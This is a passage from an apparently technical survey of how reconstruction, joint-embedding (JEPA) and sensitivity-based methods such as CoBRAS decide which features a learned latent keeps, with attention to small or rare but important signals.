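In a third experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of photographs. One of each pair learned only to reconstruct the images, while the other also learned from the class labels. The reconstruction errors were the same on both training and test images, but classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The latent had room for the useful features, and including them hardly affected reconstruction, but the reconstruction objective barely rewarded the encoder for including them. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has kept a particular small feature.

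### What later work confirms and limits

Later work supports the mismatch but finds that it depends on how strong the irrelevant features are. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains an encoder to give similar latents to two altered versions of the same input. The paper solves both exactly for linear models, using data in which some directions contain only signal and the others only noise.

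Their conditions become very simple if the only alteration is extra noise along the irrelevant directions, with $\alpha^2$ times the variance of the noise already there. Let $N$ be the largest noise variance and $S$ the smallest signal variance. Given unlimited data, reconstruction keeps the signal and drops the noise only if

$$\alpha^2 > \frac{N}{S} - 1,$$

while joint embedding needs only $\alpha^2 > 0$. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, reconstruction needs extra noise with more than eight times the natural noise variance. If the noise is weaker than the signal, reconstruction needs none. In the general version, where alterations may also disturb the signal, reconstruction is the safer choice when irrelevant features are weak and joint embedding when they are strong.

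Experiments with deep networks had similar results. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted photographs by pixelating them, blurring them or adding noise. Going from the mildest to the most severe corruption reduced a masked autoencoder's accuracy by 25.1% on average, compared with 10.5% for DINO, a joint-embedding method using the same type of network.

However, joint embedding relies on whoever designs the alterations to know roughly which directions are irrelevant. Adding noise along a hazard's direction would train the encoder to drop the hazard. Even unlimited data could not make up for badly chosen alterations in either method, but a model trained on labels learned to ignore the noise with enough examples, whatever the alterations were.

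The result of the 2024 experiment reverses for handwriting. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, repeated the projection test on six collections of handwritten lines in five languages. A model trained on the leading components nearly matched one trained on the full images, while a model trained on the trailing components could barely read at all. This makes sense because handwriting is mostly ink on a plain background, so the strokes cause most of the variance.

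The best training method changed accordingly. Trained on real handwriting, a masked autoencoder had an average character error rate of 5.5%. The best method that did not reconstruct pixels had a rate of 10.6%. It was a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which predicts the latents of hidden parts instead of their pixels. The researchers ran each experiment once, with one encoder size and only Latin scripts, but the gap is large.

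Results on photographs also vary by task. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Pixio, an improved masked autoencoder trained on 2 billion images. Compared with DINOv3, a leading encoder trained on latents, Pixio had a lower error at estimating depth indoors (0.268 against 0.320) and a higher average score on robot-learning tasks (78.4 against 75.3). Pixio scored lower when a linear classifier had to name the object in a photograph, although DINOv3's training data included images from that benchmark. So the claim that reconstruction yields poor features is too broad. It holds up best for classification, and training on pixels may work better for a robot that needs to judge distances.

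Two other results suggest that leading components can also be misleading in trained networks. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) found that, in a simulated maze, the first principal component of the latents from three widely used image encoders mostly tracked backgrounds and distractors irrelevant to control. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) predicted an image classifier's errors from the part of its features that PCA discards. With 256 components kept, the discarded part held 27.8% of the variance and predicted errors with an area under the ROC curve of 0.766, which is far from perfect but well above the 0.5 expected from pure noise.

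### Whitening

An obvious response is to stop PCA from favouring large directions at all. Whitening does this by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation,

$$z_i = \frac{v_i^\top (x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}},$$

so that every direction has variance 1. Partial versions exist too. Leznik (2026), in *Metric-Aware Principal Component Analysis (MAPCA)*, describes a family of methods with a setting that runs from ordinary PCA to full whitening. For the height, weight and chest size of ten army cadets, the most variable direction starts with 66 times the variance of the least variable one. The ratio is about 8 at the halfway setting and 1 at full whitening, where PCA has no basis left for ranking the directions.

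Suppose a machine's sensor readings vary in two directions. The first has variance 100 and is unrelated to failures. The second has variance 0.01, and a fault shifts it by 0.5, or five standard deviations. A detector raises an alarm when a reading's squared distance from a known normal reading is large. The squared distance between two normal readings averages about 200, almost all of it from the first direction, and the fault adds only 0.25. Whitening rescales both directions to variance 1. The average squared distance between normal readings is then about 4 and the fault adds 25, so the detector can easily spot it.

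If the readings also contain 1,000 directions of pure noise, each with variance 0.0001, these add only 0.2 to the average squared distance between normal readings before whitening, but 2,000 after it. The squared distance then varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 90. The fault still adds only 25, so the detector misses it again.

Whitening also leaves the signal-to-noise ratio within each direction unchanged. If 90% of the variance in the fault's direction is signal and 10% is sensor noise, whitening multiplies both by 100 and the ratio remains nine to one. It adds no information, because anyone who knows the scaling factors can undo it. It changes which features a learner or detector picks up easily, regardless of whether those features are signal or noise.

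### What can settle relevance

Two machines can have sensor readings with exactly the same distribution, yet one fails when the first principal component is extreme and the other when the last one is. A method that uses only the readings will keep the same components for both, so if it drops either of these two, it will be wrong for at least one machine, however many readings it has. The exact formulas for prediction error in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (Green and Romanov, 2024) likewise depend on the variances, the number of components kept, and how well the components line up with the true signal, which cannot be determined from the variances.

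Labels provide that missing information most directly, as in the paired autoencoders, but a rare failure has few or no labelled examples.

A system's dynamics can help distinguish signal from noise without labels. Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, simulated a system with four signal variables and four distractors, mixed into 20 measurements. As the distractors grew, the signal moved from the first four principal components to the next four. PCA still separated the two groups well, but did not identify which was the signal. An autoencoder that also learned to select the four most predictable features found the signal at most noise levels. It had trouble when the distractors were switched off entirely, because a constant zero is perfectly predictable. Predictability is a useful clue, but irrelevant features can also be predictable, like the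 blinking status light in the warehouse.

A second sensor can separate signal from noise in a different way. If two sensors both measure a feature $s$ with independent errors $n_1$ and $n_2$, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s+n_1,\; s+n_2) = \operatorname{Var}(s),$$

so the errors cancel on average and even a weak feature stands out, given enough data. A shared disturbance, such as a flickering lamp that two cameras both record, would stand out as well.

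None of this measures how much a failure matters, so we also need to specify losses. In the earlier two-sensor machine, a detector that reads the second sensor is only 0.135 percentage points more accurate than one that always reports "safe", but if each missed failure carries a loss of 10,000, it reduces the average loss by 13.5 per observation.

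## Which features does training to predict future representations leave out?

Training an encoder to predict future representations favours features that are easy to predict, and it can leave out sudden or random ones even when much depends on them. It does not reward the encoder for keeping a feature just because it fills many pixels.

### The JEPA objective

Let $x_t$ be the observation at time $t$, $f$ the encoder and $g$ the predictor, a second network that guesses the next latent from the current one. A JEPA trained on sequences minimizes

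$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(f(x_t)) - f(x_{t+1})\|^2 + \lambda\,R(f(x_t)).$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the predicted latent and the actual one. (In a world model, the predictor usually receives the action as well.) The second term, with weight $\lambda$, is the anti-collapse regulariser, which the objective needs because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target.

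Several recent world models use a regulariser called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. It projects a batch of latents onto random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard normal distribution (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026, *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*). Latents that match that distribution in every direction have uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1.

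SIGReg fixes the spread of the latent but not which features it encodes. Suppose the latent has room for one number, and the images show a bouncing ball under a lamp that slowly dims and brightens. If the ball's height and the lamp's brightness are both normally distributed, an encoder can satisfy SIGReg perfectly by outputting only the height or only the brightness. The prediction term determines which one training favours. For a normally distributed feature with variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ between successive frames, the best prediction of its next value from its current one has an average squared error of $1-\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.99$ for the lamp and 0.5 for the ball, the errors are 0.02 and 0.75, so training favours the lamp.

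Pixel variance doesn't appear in this comparison, because the encoder can scale any feature to variance 1. This helps when the important feature is faint. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, simulated 20 measurements that mixed a four-number signal with a distractor. At the highest setting, the distractor had about 1.7 times the signal's power. A linear probe recovered 50% of the signal's variance from a VAE's latent, 58% from a model trained to predict the next measurements, and 84% to 93% from three versions of JEPA.

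Huang concludes that latent prediction ignores noise however strong it is, but the simulated signal was also more predictable than the distractor. The signal followed a steady rotation with a little noise, while the distractor kept 90% of its value at each step and added a random change. If the distractor had been the more predictable one, the same objective would have favoured it.

### Slow features crowd out fast ones

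Sobal and colleagues showed in 2022 that a JEPA represented a moving object better when the background changed at random between observations than when it stayed fixed within each sequence, as Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg recount in *Predictive Closure* (2026). A fixed background is perfectly predictable, so it competes with the object for room in the latent. Levy and colleagues also describe a 2026 result from Enigma Team, in which even a small pattern took up most of the latent when it stayed fixed, but not when it changed at every observation.

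In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in three simple video games. They trained LeWorldModel, a JEPA world model that uses SIGReg, and then trained large nonlinear probes to read each part of the game from the latent. A probe error of 0 means perfect recovery, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Game | Feature | Untrained encoder | Default training | Tuned training |
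|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 |
| Pong | Bats | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 |
| Pong | Score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Dino | Cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.990 |
| Dino | Sky colour | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Golf | Moving cross | 0.296 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| Golf | Wooden background | 0.653 | 0.084 | 0.110 |

With default settings, the Pong model kept the score but lost the ball and the bats. (One caption in the paper describes the bats as kept, but the measured error shows otherwise.) An encoder with random weights had retained most of the information about the ball, so training removed it. Tuning mostly fixed Pong but not the other two games. The model kept scenery in both, but it lost the cactus that the player has to jump over in Dino and the cross that the ball has to avoid in Golf.

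In Dino, the probe's error for the player's own character fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000. This increase was not visible in the training loss.

Pong's state consists of six numbers, leaving aside velocities, and the latent has 192 dimensions, so lack of room doesn't explain the missing ball. A theorem in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) suggests a possible reason. It applies to a version of JEPA without a predictor, which pulls successive latents together while SIGReg keeps them spread out. If the world consists of independent Gaussian variables that all have the same correlation $\rho$ between frames, and the latent has one dimension for each variable, the best encoder recovers every variable up to a rotation. The proof splits any function of a variable into polynomials. A polynomial of degree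 $d$ has a correlation of only $\rho^d$ between frames, so a distorted copy of a variable always scores worse than the variable itself.

When variables change at different speeds, however, a distorted copy of a slow variable can score better than a fast variable. If the slow one has $\rho = 0.99$, its degree-2 polynomial has a correlation of 0.98, and its degree-68 polynomial is still slightly above 0.5. If the regulariser only required uncorrelated dimensions with variance 1, an encoder could fill 68 dimensions with versions of the lamp's brightness before encoding the ball would score better than adding another. SIGReg discourages this, because these polynomials are not jointly normal, but it is only one weighted penalty in the objective. Karmann and colleagues did not test whether this happened in Pong.

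Klindt and colleagues saw one variable displace another in a simulated robot arm with two joints. They trained on pairs of images from real control episodes. When the images were one frame apart, a linear probe recovered 71% of the variance for the slower joint and none for the faster one. When they were eight frames apart, it recovered 80% for the slower joint and 78% for the faster one. The result shows that the time step can matter a lot, but it doesn't isolate speed as the cause, because the data broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once.

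Longer time steps can also remove features. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stacked several JEPAs so that each level predicted twice as far ahead as the one below. In one environment, a distractor moved smoothly but occasionally teleported to a random place. Its position became harder to read at higher levels, while the agent's remained easy to read. The distractor is nearly always predictable over one step, but a longer prediction is more likely to span a teleport. If teleports happen in 1% of steps, about 8% of eight-step predictions include one. Zhang and colleagues found little such loss in environments where the fastest and slowest parts of the state changed at rates within a factor of two of each other.

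Karmann and colleagues reduced the bias by adding another training target. The latents of two successive images together had to predict a learned summary of the difference between those images. With the same setting for all three games, this brought the probe error below 0.1 for every feature, including the cactus and the cross. It also improved planning on four standard control tasks with a fixed wooden background added, where the modified model succeeded in 81.8% of attempts on average, compared with 20.4% for LeWorldModel.

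### A random cue that decides the reward

A feature can also be unpredictable at every timescale. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built an environment around such a feature. Each image is 12 by 12 pixels, and a 3-by-3 patch in one corner takes one of two states at random at every step. The agent earns a reward only if its action matches the patch's state. The rest of the image is a moving pattern that follows a fixed rule.

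A linear probe on the JEPA's latent identified the patch's state 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A nonlinear estimate of the mutual information was also zero. The latent had not collapsed, since its variation was spread over roughly 40 dimensions. Increasing its size to 1,024 dimensions raised the probe's accuracy to only 56%. An encoder trained by reconstruction kept the patch perfectly. In a second environment, the JEPA also kept a similar patch perfectly if the patch never changed during a sequence.

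Pendharkar restored the feature by also training the encoder to predict the reward. With rewards recorded for 2% of the steps, the probe's accuracy rose to 77%, and with 5% it reached 100%. The reward in this environment depended on the patch at every step, but a rare hazard would affect far fewer of the recorded rewards.

Unpredictability probably doesn't fully explain these results. Pendharkar also tested a patch that the agent's actions controlled, and gave the predictor those actions. This made the patch's next value predictable, but the probe still identified its state only 51% of the time. All the environments were tiny and synthetic, and Pendharkar makes no claim about how often large JEPAs lose features this way.

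### Predictive closure

Slowness and predictability both describe one feature at a time. Levy and colleagues argue that these measures therefore do not capture how features help predict one another. A traffic light may change at random, but its current colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride or stop. If the latent includes the cyclist, adding the light makes the next latent easier to predict.

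Their account, called predictive closure, therefore compares whole sets of features. Let $Y_t(S)$ be the values of the features in set $S$ at time $t$. Under their assumptions, an ideally trained encoder represents a set that solves

$$\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

A set of features is feasible if an encoder can represent all of it and its entropy equals the latent's fixed entropy. The objective selects a feasible set whose present values contain the most information about their own future values.

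The regulariser fixes the distribution of the latent and therefore its entropy. The mutual information between successive latents equals this entropy minus the remaining uncertainty about the next latent given the current one. If prediction errors are Gaussian and equally large in every direction, a smaller squared error always means less remaining uncertainty, so minimising the error maximises the mutual information. The latent and the full set of features it represents determine each other, so minimising the error also maximises the mutual information between successive values of the full set.

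This result assumes that every encoder matches the target distribution exactly, which SIGReg achieves only approximately. If the prediction errors aren't Gaussian, minimizing the prediction loss only maximizes a lower bound on the information, and a light that switches at random between two colours is unlikely to produce Gaussian errors.

The remaining uncertainty has two parts:

$$H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t) = \underbrace{H(Y_{t+1}\mid X_t)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(X_t;\,Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t)}_{\text{predictive leakage}},$$

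where $X_t$ is the whole current observation. Aleatoric uncertainty is what nobody could predict even from the full image. Predictive leakage is what the full image reveals about the set's future but the set's own current values do not. Leaving out the light creates leakage, because the image shows whether the cyclist is about to ride and the latent doesn't.

Suppose the light changes at random at every step, and the cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now. A neon sign also flickers at random but affects nothing. The wall and the floor are each one of two colours, which stay fixed during a clip. Each feature has one bit of entropy, and the latent holds exactly two bits.

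| Features kept | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Information about their own future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon sign and cyclist | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Light and cyclist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wall and cyclist | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall and floor | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The light and the neon sign are equally unpredictable, but the light is worth slightly more because it removes the leakage about the cyclist. Levy and colleagues call this cross-subsidization. They predict that the latent will represent such a light whenever it represents the cyclist. This is slightly too strong, because in this example the wall can replace the light without making the training objective worse. The best choice here is to keep the wall and the floor and drop all the traffic.

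Any purely random feature adds only the information its current value gives about the future of the other features in the set, which cannot exceed its own entropy. A one-bit light therefore adds at most one bit, however many road users obey it. An independent feature that stays fixed and takes up the same space in the latent always adds its full entropy, so the light can at best match it. Random warning signals are therefore most likely to be left out in scenes with enough steady detail to fill the latent.

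### Tests of predictive closure

Levy and colleagues tested their account on small JEPAs whose latents had only three numbers, too few to keep every feature. The images were collages of photographs. They trained probes on the latent to measure what it kept.

In the traffic-light test, each collage contained two photographs and a small light. At every step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability $q$ the light determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. The light changed at random, so its own future was equally unpredictable at every $q$. The light still became easier to decode as $q$ rose from 0 to 1, so its own predictability alone cannot explain the effect. The light carries about 0.19 bits of information about which photograph will change when $q = 0.5$, and one bit when $q = 1$. These collages had no varied but fixed background, which was the strongest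 competitor in the example above. Giving SIGReg more weight weakened the effect.

Another test showed that a feature can disappear because something unrelated to it becomes more predictable. Four photographs formed two pairs, A with B and C with D, and within each pair a photograph could be copied into its partner's place at the next step. Levy and colleagues raised the average copying probability for C and D from 0.75 to 0.95 by changing only how often C was copied to D, while the average for A and B stayed at 0.80. In all three training runs, the latent switched from representing A and B better to representing C and D better.

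A predictive set can also be too large to fit in the latent. With A and B at a copying probability of 0.85, the researchers enlarged a competing cycle from 2 photographs to 16 while keeping its average at 0.93. Probe accuracy on the cycle's photographs fell with each increase. At 16 photographs, the latent represented A and B better than the cycle in all three runs, but in only one of three with a weaker regulariser.

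The account also suggests that training a latent to keep one feature could help it retain another. Levy and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that required the latent to reconstruct a coarse version of C. At the largest weight they tried, probes read D almost as accurately as C, even though D was never a reconstruction target. The main test used one training run per setting. By the same logic, training a latent to keep the cyclist could help it keep the light.

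They also tried giving C directly to the predictor as side information, without requiring the latent to contain it. D became easier to read from the latent when C was copied to D at least 75% of the time, but harder to read at 60%. A became easier to read and B mostly became harder, which predictive closure doesn't explain, since under it those two matter only as a pair. At the highest copying probability, C became harder to read from the latent. Giving a warning light's state to the predictor could therefore help the latent keep what the light predicts, but would remove a reason to keep the state of the light itself.

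The experiments support the predicted direction of most effects, but they provide little evidence about how strong those effects are in large models trained on natural video.

### Losing the object the agent controls

Zhu and colleagues found a loss that is harder to explain. In their simulation, a white ball bounces around on its own, and the agent has to push a red ball to a target without hitting the white one. They trained LeWorldModel with SIGReg, and its latents were widely spread, so it had not collapsed. Yet across pairs of images, the distance between the two latents had almost no rank correlation with how far the red ball had moved (−0.0008), compared with 0.40 for the white ball.

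Planning succeeded only 1.1% of the time with targets four steps away. The planner searches for actions whose predicted latent is close to the latent of the goal image, which doesn't work if the distance between latents is unrelated to the red ball's position. When Zhu and colleagues also trained the latent to predict features computed from both balls' positions, success rose to 92.4%. The position labels came from the simulator, so someone had to decide in advance which objects mattered.

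A correlation between distances is a weaker test than a probe, because the red ball's position could still be in the latent in a form that barely affects distances. A planning failure doesn't prove that an encoder dropped something either. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park et al., 2026) compared a model trained on the exact likelihood of its observations with two JEPA-style models in *Flappy Bird*. The first passed 100 pipes in all ten games, and the other two never passed more than one pipe. But one of the failing models had an invertible encoder, which cannot lose information, so its failure must have had another cause.

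If the latent did lose the red ball, poor predictability is an unlikely cause, because the ball moves only in response to actions and the predictor receives those actions. Levy and colleagues suggest that giving a JEPA the agent's actions should favour features that the agent affects, but they did not test this with real actions. The red ball, the bats in Pong and Pendharkar's controllable patch all count against this as a general rule. One possible explanation is that many features of a scene are almost perfectly predictable once the action is known. The loss is then nearly the same whichever of them the latent keeps, and the outcome may depend on which ones the encoder learns first. Inverse dynamics addresses this problem directly by training the latent so that the action taken can be predicted from it.

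### What this implies for rare warnings

None of these experiments made the warning signal rare, so the step to rare states is an inference from the objective. Suppose a warning lamp lights up at random in a fraction $p$ of frames, and each time a forklift crosses the robot's path in the next frame. Let the forklift shift the latent by a distance $d$ and the lamp shift it by $\ell$, if the encoder keeps them. The average prediction error from these events depends on what the latent includes:

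| Kept in the latent | Added error | With p = 0.001, d = 3, ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift only | $p(1-p)d^2$ | 0.009 |
| Lamp and forklift | $p(1-p)\ell^2$ | 0.001 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the latent keeps the forklift, keeping the lamp too lowers the prediction error, because the predictor can then use the lamp to predict when the forklift will arrive. But the reduction is only 0.008 per frame, about a hundredth of the error from the bouncing ball in the earlier example. Dropping both lowers the error further, as long as the encoder can fill the space with something predictable.

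Encoding the lamp can save at most about 0.011 bits per frame, the same as for the one-in-a-thousand obstacle in the warehouse. Doing so uses correspondingly little capacity, but the saving is so small that minor imperfections in training could easily outweigh it.

SIGReg may also make this lamp harder to represent. A latent coordinate reserved for the lamp and scaled to variance 1 would stay near zero and jump to about 32 whenever the lamp lit up. SIGReg would penalize this coordinate because a standard normal variable practically never behaves that way. The encoder would have to place the lamp in the far tail of a coordinate that it mostly uses for something else.

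A random warning is therefore most likely to be kept if it also helps predict common events that the latent keeps, as a lamp does if it lights up for every passing vehicle. Rare states that last should be more likely to be kept than sudden ones. An obstacle that appears in one clip in a thousand but stays in place throughout is as predictable from frame to frame as the colour of the wall, so keeping it adds almost nothing to the prediction error. Methods for studying rare molecular transitions, such as time-lagged autoencoders, use the same preference for slow features.

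## How can a feature's influence on the future be weighed against its variance?

Reconstruction favours features with high variance, and latent prediction favours features that are easy to predict. Engineers who build fast approximations of fluid simulations often judge a feature by how much a small change in it would alter what happens later. They need this criterion for shear flows, such as jets, in which layers of fluid slide past each other, because a disturbance with almost no energy can draw energy from the main flow and grow large.

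In *Optimizing Oblique Projections for Nonlinear Systems using Trajectories*, Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2021) built a model of a simulated jet from its 50 leading principal components. The components captured 99.6% of the variance, but the model's forecasts diverged from the simulation.

A textbook example that Otto, Macchio and Rowley (2023), in *Learning Nonlinear Projections for Reduced-Order Modeling of Dynamical Systems using Constrained Autoencoders*, repeat has only three variables:

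$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 100x_3 + u, \quad \dot x_2 = -2x_2 + 100x_3 + u, \quad \dot x_3 = -5x_3 + u.$$

The output is their sum, and $u$ is an outside push. If a brief push sets all three variables to 1, $x_3$ starts decaying at once, but it drives $x_1$ up to about 14 within 0.4 time units. Over the whole run, $x_3$ accounts for 0.04% of the total squared size of the three variables, so PCA with two components keeps approximately $x_1$ and $x_2$. Without $x_3$, both decay from 1, and the model misses the growth.

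### Balanced truncation

Balanced truncation, which Moore introduced in 1981, ranks directions by two quantities together. For a linear system $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with output $y = Cx$, these come from two matrices called Gramians:

$$W_c = \int_0^\infty e^{At}BB^\top e^{A^\top t}\,dt, \qquad W_o = \int_0^\infty e^{A^\top t}C^\top C e^{At}\,dt.$$

The first measures how strongly inputs excite each direction. The second measures how much output follows if the system starts displaced in that direction. For the three-variable system, the diagonal entries are:

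| Variable | Excitation by the input | Effect on the output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 184 | 0.5 | 92 |
| $x_2$ | 79 | 0.25 | 20 |
| $x_3$ | 0.1 | 451 | 45 |

The product moves $x_3$ from last place to second. (This simplified ranking ignores correlations between the variables. The full method changes coordinates so that both matrices become diagonal and equal, then drops the coordinates with the smallest entries.)

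Unlike PCA, the product also does not depend on the choice of units. If a change of units multiplies a variable's variance by some factor, it divides the squared effect of a one-unit change by the same factor, so their product stays the same.

Balanced truncation is designed for linear systems, so engineers who apply it to a fluid first linearize the equations around one state of the flow. The standard version also needs a stable system, because the Gramians of an unstable one are infinite (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026, *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*).

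Which ranking works better can depend on the state being modelled. Zong, Maia and colleagues (2025), in *State-dependent convergence of Galerkin-based reduced-order models for Couette flow*, studied a fluid between two walls that move in opposite directions. Models built by balanced truncation best captured the growth of disturbances near the smooth, laminar flow, while PCA did best in turbulence. The PCA components came from a simulation of the turbulence itself, which gave them an advantage there, but the result still counts against the idea that a sensitivity-based ranking always beats a variance-based one.

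### CoBRAS step by step

*Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) extends the idea to nonlinear systems with CoBRAS (covariance balancing reduction using adjoint snapshots), which measures sensitivity along simulated trajectories instead of around one state.

Let $F(x)$ be the sequence of outputs that follows from state $x$ over a chosen number of time steps. CoBRAS uses two averages over sampled states:

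$$W_x = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top], \qquad W_g = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(x)\,\nabla F(x)^\top].$$

The state covariance $W_x$ measures how much the state varies in each direction, and the gradient covariance $W_g$ measures how much future outputs change, on average, when the state moves slightly in that direction.

A linear encoder and decoder together form a projection $P$, which keeps $r$ numbers and loses $(I-P)x$. Let $\hat F(Px)$ be the best possible prediction of the outputs from what remains. If the states and inputs are jointly Gaussian, its error satisfies

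$$\mathbb{E}\|F(x)-\hat F(Px)\|^2 \leq \operatorname{Tr}\!\left[W_g(I-P)W_x(I-P)^\top\right].$$

In one dimension this is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, $\operatorname{Var} f(x) \leq \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(x)^2]$. If we don't know $x$ and predict $f(x)$ by its mean, the mean squared error is at most the variance of $x$ times the average squared slope of $f$. Replacing $W_g$ with the identity matrix turns the right-hand side of the general inequality into the average squared reconstruction error, which PCA minimizes.

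Suppose a state has two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and average squared sensitivities of 0.01 and 400. The latent can keep only one. PCA keeps the first, which has 99% of the variance, so the bound on the prediction error is 1 × 400 = 400. Keeping the second instead lowers the bound to 100 × 0.01 = 1.

A noise direction that doesn't affect the outputs adds nothing to the bound, whatever its variance, so the method doesn't amplify noise the way whitening does. Somebody still has to choose the outputs, and that choice requires a judgement about what matters.

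To find the best projection, CoBRAS puts sampled states in the columns of a matrix $X$ and sampled gradients in the columns of $Y$, scaled so that $W_x = XX^\top$ and $W_g = YY^\top$. The bound then equals

$$\|Y^\top X - Y^\top P X\|_F^2,$$

where the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ multiplies one gradient by one state, which gives a rough estimate of how much that state's displacement would contribute to a future output. The matrix $Y^\top PX$ has rank at most $r$. The problem is therefore to approximate $Y^\top X$ by a matrix of rank $r$, and the singular value decomposition

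$$Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$$

solves it exactly. Keeping the $r$ largest singular values leaves a bound of $\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2$. In the two-coordinate example the singular values are 20 and 1. The resulting encoder and decoder are

$$z = \Sigma_r^{-1/2}U_r^\top Y^\top x, \qquad \hat x = XV_r\Sigma_r^{-1/2}z,$$

so the gradients determine what the encoder reads, and the states determine how the decoder fills in the rest.

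This calculation stays manageable for very large systems. With 100,000 state variables, $W_x$ would have 10 billion entries, but $Y^\top X$ has only one row per gradient and one column per sampled state. CoBRAS computes each gradient by running the linearized simulation backwards in time from a random combination of future outputs, the same calculation as backpropagation in a neural network. One backward run takes about as much computation as a forward one.

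Recording outputs without gradients would be far less efficient. Suppose the outputs depend linearly on only 40 directions out of 100,000. Otto and colleagues show that 40 random gradients almost always identify those directions, while identifying them from examples of states and their outputs would take at least 99,960 examples.

### Tests on three variables and on a jet

Otto and colleagues first tested CoBRAS on a nonlinear relative of the earlier example, which their 2021 paper had introduced:

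$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 20x_1x_3 + u, \quad \dot x_2 = -2x_2 + 20x_2x_3 + u, \quad \dot x_3 = -5x_3 + u.$$

If all three variables start at 1, $x_1$ climbs to about 25 by time 0.6 while $x_3$ only decays. Linearizing around zero removes the products $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$, which leaves three variables that decay without affecting one another. Ordinary balanced truncation therefore misses the growth. Gradients along the actual trajectory capture it. A small change in the starting value of $x_3$ changes $x_1$ at its peak by about 93 times as much, compared with 25 times for the same change in the starting value of $x_1$.

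Using 22 states sampled from two trajectories, CoBRAS produced a two-variable model. On 100 new trajectories, the model's forecasts were about as accurate as those from TrOOP, the 2021 paper's method, which adjusts the projection by gradient descent to minimize forecast error directly.

The second test used a simulated jet with 100,000 state variables. The researchers disturbed the flow near the nozzle with 12 pushes of different strengths for training and 25 for testing. Each method had to represent the flow with 40 numbers.

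| Method | Reconstruction of the flow | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Lowest error at nearly all times | Missed the growth of the disturbance |
| Balanced truncation (approximate) | Poor once nonlinear effects mattered | Caught the initial growth, then blew up |
| CoBRAS | Better than PCA until about time 5, then worse | Caught the initial growth, but inaccurate later |
| TrOOP, starting from CoBRAS | Better than PCA until about time 5, then worse | Much more accurate at later times |

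PCA reconstructed the flow best but failed to forecast it, probably because its leading components described large vortices downstream rather than the small disturbance that grows into them. Starting TrOOP from PCA didn't solve the problem, because the optimization got stuck at a worse solution.

CoBRAS was less reliable than this comparison suggests. Some latent sizes consistently gave accurate forecasts, but others produced models that diverged on the larger disturbances. This can happen despite the bound, which limits only the error of the best possible prediction from the latent. A particular model that runs forward from that latent can do much worse.

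A nonlinear version of CoBRAS replaces the inner products in $Y^\top X$ with a kernel, a function that compares two states in a much larger space of features. Otto and colleagues compared it with kernel PCA on the same jet, using 15 and 30 latent numbers. Kernel PCA reconstructed the flow more accurately after about time 10, but its models forecast no better than always predicting no disturbance. The kernel CoBRAS models forecast better at nearly all times.

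### Bursts and rogue waves

The jet's important feature was small but appeared in every test run. In *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections*, Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues (2026) applied CoBRAS to systems whose important events are also rare. One was a simulated turbulent flow, described by 65,536 numbers, that occasionally dissipates energy in a burst. They used the dissipation rate over the next four time units as the output, then trained a classifier on the latent to predict bursts.

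Two CoBRAS coordinates predicted bursts about as well as eight or more principal components. They also detected more of the coming bursts than a classifier given the entire flow, presumably because it had to find the relevant pattern among thousands of irrelevant numbers. The advantage over PCA was largest for bursts less than 10 time units away and narrowed in more turbulent flows, where bursts were more common. The classifier caught only about half of the bursts when forecasting 16 or more time units ahead.

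In a network of 101 model neurons that sometimes all fire together, half of the state variables were about ten times smaller than the others, so PCA largely left them out, but CoBRAS kept them. Its coordinates also singled out neuron 23, which matches an earlier finding that the risk of a large event jumps once 23 neurons are active. A classifier using two coordinates recognized 87% of the states that led to an event within 50 time units and 96% of those that didn't. However, if just 1% of states led to an event, only about 18% of the alarms would be correct.

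Zolman and colleagues also used the coordinates to prevent events. In the turbulent flow, their controller pushed the state back towards its usual range in the two-dimensional latent, which eliminated the bursts in a run that had several without control. This is better evidence than prediction alone that the latent contains something that causes the bursts, although the published demonstrations follow individual runs.

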